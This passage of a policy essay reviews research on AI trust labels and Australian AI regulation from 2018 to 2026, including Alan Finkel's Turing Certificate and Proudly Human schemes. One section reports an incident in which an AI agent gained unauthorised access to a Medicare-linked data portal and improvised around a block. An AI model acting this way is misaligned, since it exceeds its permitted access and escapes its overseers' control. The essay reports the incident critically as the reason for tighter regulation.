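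Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, studied products more like the kitchen speaker. She showed fictional voice assistants and smart fridges to 100 people in Germany and Austria. Some products had no label, and others had a traffic-light label for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness. Trust and the intention to use a product rose with the level on the label, and participants said they would pay more for a higher level. The labels had no effect on opinions of the brand, perhaps because participants saw each pairing only once.

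Participants rated products without a label about the same as products with the intermediate one. This is a problem for a voluntary stamp, which relies on shoppers becoming suspicious when it is missing. Pfeuffer notes that shoppers might instead assume nobody has assessed the product yet. She concludes that the law should require labels with several levels, so that a poor product has to display its result.

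*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025), however, used a different design and found that such assurances made almost no difference to trust or to the amount people invested. The researchers asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an online bank. One group was told nothing about the quality of its automated adviser. Another read that a reliable agency had certified it as unbiased, and a third that a mathematical proof showed it would take their preferences into account. A fourth group had a certified human adviser. News that the investment had succeeded or failed had a much larger effect than any of these assurances.

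The studies' designs probably explain part of the disagreement between their results. Scharowski's and Pfeuffer's participants saw products with and without labels, which draws attention to the label, whereas each of Tausch's groups saw only one adviser. Shoppers comparing boxes on a shelf are more like Pfeuffer's participants, while someone who already has the app is more like Tausch's and will tend to judge it by results. People can judge an investment that way, but the family with the speaker may never see the result of a privacy failure.

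Even if a label changes how much people say they trust an AI system, it may not change their behaviour much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three warnings on 2,610 people using a flattering AI system. The two more specific warnings lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had limited effect on how far people followed the system's advice.

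### Whether the trust is deserved

Pfeuffer assigned her labels to products at random and never told participants what the thresholds were. Participants still trusted the products with green labels more. This design was a sensible way to isolate the label's effect, and the result also shows that a label can raise trust even when it reflects nothing about the product. Some of Scharowski's interviewees worried about this and spoke of "blind trust".

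The best evidence on real marks comes from the privacy seals that many websites displayed in the 2000s, issued by two American certifiers, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared the certifiers' member lists with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites automatically. The software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed, and it installed downloads on separate virtual computers to check for spyware.

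| Sites | Number | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is informative only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. About 0.17 per cent of the trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, against 0.38 per cent of the untrustworthy ones, so a shopper who saw the seal had reason to trust the site less. Economists call this adverse selection, where the sellers with the most to hide are the most eager to buy the seal.

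Edelman blamed weak checks. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments and, by one report he cited, had revoked two certificates in ten years. The companies it certified also paid its fees. TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes first. That shows some scrutiny, but it doesn't explain why certified sites did worse than uncertified ones. A better defence is that SiteAdvisor tested for spam and spyware, while TRUSTe certified privacy policies. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answered that users read the seal as a general sign of good conduct.

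BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, and its members did better, though with so few sites the difference could be due to chance. Its strictness also limited its reach. The scheme had a backlog, issued only 631 certificates and eventually closed to new applicants. Finkel's outside audits would have avoided TRUSTe's reliance on self-assessment, but his stamp would also have had to become common enough for shoppers to recognise, which BBBOnLine's privacy seal never did. His auditors, too, would probably have charged the applicants they assessed. Edelman suggested making certifiers liable for negligent approvals and publishing complaints about certified sites. Either measure would have given Finkel's auditors a reason to reject applicants who were paying them.

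### Which sellers would apply

Sellers with weak reputations may want a mark for innocent reasons. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (Kido and Ohtsubo, 2026) examines 960,029 eBay listings for Pokémon trading cards, whose value depends on their condition. Sellers could pay an outside company to grade a card, describe its condition themselves, or make no claim. Those with weaker reputations were slightly more likely to pay for grading, while those with stronger ones more often described the condition themselves. A newcomer with an excellent card has good reason to pay for grading, which cannot make a poor card better. By analogy, an unknown start-up might be the keenest applicant for a Turing Stamp without being the least honest.

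The card's value mattered more, as sellers paid for grading mainly when the card was expensive. Only 4 per cent of listings were for graded cards. Kido and Ohtsubo explain the choice with a model in which an honest seller compares the grading fee with the extra price a certificate brings. Suppose buyers would pay A$100 for a speaker that respects their privacy and nothing for one that doesn't, and they think 30 per cent of unlabelled speakers are good. They will pay A$30 for an unlabelled one, so a stamp is worth up to A$70 to an honest maker. If they think half are good, it is worth only A$50. Pfeuffer's participants gave unlabelled products middling marks, so an honest company selling to buyers like them would have less to gain from applying. The fee would be hardest to recover on cheap, low-risk products.

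The difference between the cards and the speaker helps Finkel's case. Buyers have some reason to trust an eBay seller's description because they eventually receive the card, can see if the description was false and can leave bad feedback. A family with the speaker in its kitchen can't check the company's promise this way, so the company can break it for years without damaging its reputation. Inspection would therefore protect the family better than reputation does, provided the inspectors really check.

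## What followed in Australian policy, and Finkel's second trust mark, 2018 to 2026

The federal government had already set money aside for AI ethics when Finkel spoke at the CEDA lunch. The Treasurer handed down the budget on 8 May 2018, ten days before that speech and four days before the World Economic Forum article that introduced the Turing Certificate. The budget gave CSIRO and Data61 $30 million for AI. Riley reported that the money covered a technology roadmap, a standards framework and a national AI ethics framework.

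Finkel's speech therefore cannot have prompted the government to take up AI ethics. He advised ministers and had been talking about ethical standards for developers since November 2017, so he may have pressed the case in private. But he called the money a "promising first instalment", which sounds more like a supporter of the plan than its author.

Many people were writing about trust and ethics in AI by 2018, so a later policy's use of those words does not show that Finkel influenced it. A policy that named him, proposed a mark for buyers or required an outside audit would be better evidence of his influence.

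### The ethics framework and the talks on standards

Data61 and the industry department released a discussion paper on the ethics framework in April 2019. That October, Finkel told a summit of research universities in Melbourne that the framework aimed to build public trust and guide businesses and governments. He took no credit for it and did not mention the certificate. The certificate was relevant to his speech, because he had wanted an ethics audit for home assistants a year earlier and had just complained about a Google patent for sensors and cameras that could monitor a home closely enough to work out which book someone was reading in bed.

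He again used in vitro fertilisation (IVF) as a model, this time focusing on legislation. A committee led by the Monash professor Louis Waller had examined the ethical and legal issues, and its report led Victoria to become the first government in the world to regulate IVF. Finkel's own AI project that year, for the National Science and Technology Council, was about manufacturing.

The government published its AI Ethics Principles in November 2019 and announced that several large businesses would try them out. According to Sadler, in *Alan Finkel on AI ethics and law*, the framework was voluntary and "aspirational", and critics called it "fluffy" and a public relations exercise. The principles had no auditor, which made them closer to the Asimov stamp than to the Turing Certificate.

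By then Finkel was asking for firmer measures. According to Sadler, he told Federal Court judges that uncertainty about how existing law applied to AI was a serious danger. To guard against bias, he suggested that no single AI tool for assessing risk should have more than a small share of the market. A trust mark could work against that aim, because buyers who relied on it might all choose the same few certified tools.

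Standards Australia, with which Finkel had discussed the certificate, consulted on AI in 2019 and published a roadmap for AI standards in March 2020. Five months later, in what he expected to be his last major speech on AI as Chief Scientist, Finkel mentioned "tentative steps", by which he may have meant the roadmap. He still argued that Australia should help to establish the certificate, so he evidently did not think anyone had done so. His reason was partly commercial. Australia sold its food and university places on quality, and he thought it would also benefit from a system that rewarded quality in technology.

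Finkel's most direct route into policy was the Australian Human Rights Commission's three-year project on technology. He sat on its advisory committee from the beginning and described the certificate at the conference that launched the project, but his membership doesn't show what he persuaded the committee to do. In the 2020 speech, he said the certificate did not suit uses of AI that affect people's freedom and safety. He then discussed the project and the government's principles under those uses, so by his own account neither was a version of the certificate.

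Finkel had also become less hopeful about rules. He said that laws, guidelines and appeals to companies' better judgement all seemed to do little to change the business models of corporations that tracked people online. He now hoped for phones powerful enough to interpret their owners' questions themselves and contact the cloud only anonymously, for answers. He wanted such an assistant to be as loyal to him as his dog, Bessie. Audits are bad at stopping companies from finding new uses for recordings, and such phones would help because the companies would never receive the recordings.

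### Voluntary guidance and the guardrails, 2024 and 2025

In September 2024 the industry minister, Ed Husic, released a Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which took effect immediately and gave practical guidance to businesses whose uses of AI were high-risk (Husic, 2024, *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer*). He also opened a four-week consultation on ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. The government could add the guardrails to existing rules, pass a framework law to adapt those rules, or pass a separate Australian AI Act. Husic didn't mention Finkel or a trust mark, but he said, much as Finkel had argued six years earlier, that more people needed to use AI and that this required building trust.

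The proposed guardrails included conformity assessment, which brought Australian policy closer to Finkel's audit. But conformity assessment means any procedure that shows a product, process or organisation meets its requirements, including a manufacturer's check of its own product, so requiring it would not necessarily mean requiring an outside audit. The guardrails were also for high-risk AI and would have been compulsory, while Finkel had designed a voluntary scheme for low-risk products.

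The government took a different course in its National AI Plan, which *From Principles to Power Points*, a briefing by the law firm Clayton Utz, dates to December 2025. The plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, omits the ten guardrails. Existing laws would remain the foundation for regulating AI, and regulators would deal with it in their own fields. A new AI Safety Institute would test emerging systems and advise the regulators, and businesses would get voluntary guidance built around six practices. The government kept the option of further regulation if these measures proved inadequate.

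The chapter's most useful finding for the family with the kitchen speaker came from a Treasury review, which concluded that Australians have the same consumer law protections, including on safety, when they buy AI products as when they buy ordinary goods. The family therefore has some legal protection even if the speaker has no certification stamp, but it can use its rights only if it discovers that something has gone wrong.

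The Department of Industry, Science and Resources also said it would update its guidance to reflect "evolving global norms and certification schemes". This is the closest the chapter comes to Finkel's idea, but the department left others to create the schemes.

One such scheme is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. It resembles the part of Finkel's proposal that covered companies, but not the part that covered products.

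### The planned law of 2026

The government changed direction on 15 July 2026. In his University of Sydney speech *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese (2026) announced a set of Australian Standards for AI that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory". That day he also established an Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department to coordinate their design. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called the announcement a "significant policy pivot".

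These standards differed from the kind Finkel had in mind. The July announcement dealt mostly with large data centres, including where companies could build them and how the centres would minimise water use. The centres would also have to put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out. Separate rules would give writers, musicians, artists and journalists control over the use of their work to train AI. *AI in Australia's interests*, a media release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton on the same announcement, promised a simpler process for verifying compliance with energy, water, safety and other requirements, but no mark for products. Neither the speech nor the release mentioned Finkel.

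Albanese cited Australia's ban on social media for under-16s, which he had announced in September 2024, as a model of what the country could do. He asked his audience to imagine the difference if the world had acted a decade earlier. Finkel had proposed a voluntary mark for social media, but the government chose to legislate, at least for children.

A security breach then moved policy closer to requiring outside audits. In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the country's universal healthcare system. On 10 November Albanese announced mandatory safeguards for companies developing frontier AI, the most advanced models. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that these companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and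 deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents. A new regulator could impose significant penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* added that companies would have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks.

This plan goes further than Finkel's in that a company could not avoid evaluation by declining to apply, and the regulator would have powers that a private certifier lacks. It also covers more than the finished product, as Finkel wanted, because evaluators would examine the models and security rules would apply to the development process. But it does not offer shoppers a symbol, and it would not directly cover the Brisbane start-up unless the company built its own frontier models. The start-up would more likely buy access to another company's models.

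The cause was also different. White described the measures as the government's response to the Medicare incident, and The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) placed them in the context of a wider series of hacking incidents involving AI companies. Finkel had called this way of making rules "scandal and response" and had hoped to avoid it.

The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, included comments from Chetan Arora, who works on the engineering of AI agents at Monash University. He welcomed the move away from relying on companies to report on themselves. He said self-reporting had failed in the Medicare case, where news of the breach took about three months to reach the government and then arrived in a generic inbox. He also thought the plan was only half complete. The agent had received a vague goal and no firm instruction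 to stop, so it improvised when it was blocked. Arora wanted companies to document what each agent may do unsupervised, what needs a person's approval and what it must never do. Without that, he warned, a company could "tick every box" while its agents kept working around boundaries that nobody had written down.

Finkel's auditors would have had the same trouble, because he never specified what they should look for. Arora's proposal would give them something to check. His colleague Geoff Webb wanted the law to hold both those who create AI systems and those who deploy them responsible for what the systems do. That could cover employers who misuse certified software, whom Finkel's scheme left out.

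As of early December 2026, the safeguards were still only planned. Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* reported that they would form part of the Australian AI Standards legislation, which Albanese had said in July he aimed to bring to Parliament early in 2027. Xinhua reported that the government had also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of AI cyber breaches. One recommendation was to consider criminal penalties for the worst failures to comply.

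### Proudly Human

In the first half of 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT, Finkel was about to publish a book on Australia's move to renewable energy. He returned to trust marks because he feared that readers would think software had helped him write it. Schwartz (2026), in *My Certified Organic, Biodynamic, Wildcrafted, Cold-pressed, Unfiltered Novel*, reports that Finkel asked his publisher to print a declaration at the front saying that AI had played no part in writing the book, apart from its hidden role in web searches.

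Finkel soon decided that an author's word was not enough. In 2018 he had similarly moved from the Asimov stamp, which relied on a promise, to the Turing Certificate, which relied on an audit. He developed Proudly Human, a Melbourne-based service that certifies human-made work, with a few part-time engineers and Trevor Woods, a former university executive who became its founding chief executive.

An author pays $99 (Schwartz does not specify US or Australian dollars) and signs a declaration that they used AI only within the limits published on the website. Authors may use AI for research, checking spelling and grammar, and editorial prompting, but not to generate paragraphs or chapters. Finkel calls this the *de minimis* standard, after the legal term for something too small to matter, and says it came from the US Copyright Office.

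The author then uploads the manuscript, and the company runs it through a system that Finkel described only as "very sophisticated". If the system judges the text to be human, the author gets the certificate. If not, the author can appeal. Finkel told Schwartz that the company keeps its method secret so that people cannot game it.

He and Woods are confident that the method is right 99 per cent of the time. They gave the example of a philosopher who submitted two texts on the same topic, one his own and one by Anthropic's AI model Claude, which he had carefully trained to imitate him. Proudly Human detected the imitation. That was a hard test, but a single test is little evidence of how often the method fails.

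The 99 per cent figure could also describe very different marks. If 1,000 authors apply and 100 of them submit text written by AI, a method that is right 99 per cent of the time makes ten mistakes. If it is equally accurate on both kinds of text, it wrongly refuses nine honest authors and certifies one AI text. If all ten mistakes are AI texts that it certifies, a tenth of the AI texts get through. Readers and honest authors facing an appeal would want to know which kind of mistake is more common. A system that recognises wholly artificial books might also miss a single AI-written chapter in a novel whose other forty chapters are the author's own, even though that chapter breaks the published limits.

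Proudly Human has since taken on bigger clients. In July 2026 it certified *Maps of Hope*, Australian Catholic University's collection of Pope Leo XIV's early speeches and messages, including the foreword, the introduction and two academic contributions. Proudly Human announced this in "Even The Pope Didn't Get A Shortcut". In October, Times Higher Education's *New ‘trust mark’ promises to certify ‘personally earned’ degrees* (2026) reported that the company had moved into university qualifications. Degrees are harder to certify than books because a student can also cheat by paying another person to write an essay, so evidence that a human wrote it would not be enough.

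Finkel's language has also become stronger. At the book's Australian launch, according to ACU's *Australia’s former Chief Scientist says AI a threat to human creativity*, he called it "a fundamental right" to know whether a human or an AI had made a book, a video or a piece of music. The Bookseller's *Proudly Human founder* reported that he wanted stronger safeguards for creators against AI-generated content. A right to know would normally require somebody to provide the information, but Proudly Human is voluntary, so human authors bear the effort and expense while a publisher of AI-written novels can ignore it. The National AI Centre, whose guidance is also voluntary, instead advises businesses to label or watermark content that AI has made or changed.

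### How the two marks compare

| | Turing Certificate | Proudly Human |
|---|---|---|
| What it certifies | The ethics of an AI product and its maker | That a person made the work |
| Who sets the standard | An expert body, with consumer groups and industry | The company, using a US copyright test |
| Who checks | Independent auditors | The company |
| Is the standard public? | Nobody wrote one | Yes |
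| Is the checking method public? | Only in outline | No |

Proudly Human has a much easier question to answer, because whether an AI wrote a chapter is a matter of fact, even when the answer is hard to find, while people can disagree indefinitely about whether a speaker's maker is ethical. Shetler's objection to certifying ethics therefore has little force here, though authors may still argue about where to set the limit on AI help. A printed book also stays the same after certification, whereas an April update could change the kitchen speaker after its audit.

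Proudly Human is weaker on independence. It is a third party to the author and reader, but it sets the limits, tests the manuscript and sells the certificate. In 2018 Finkel separated standard-setting from testing and asked who was auditing the technology companies. Proudly Human could be audited without revealing its method if an outside tester submitted a few hundred manuscripts of known origin, including some of mixed origin, and published how many of each kind the system got wrong.
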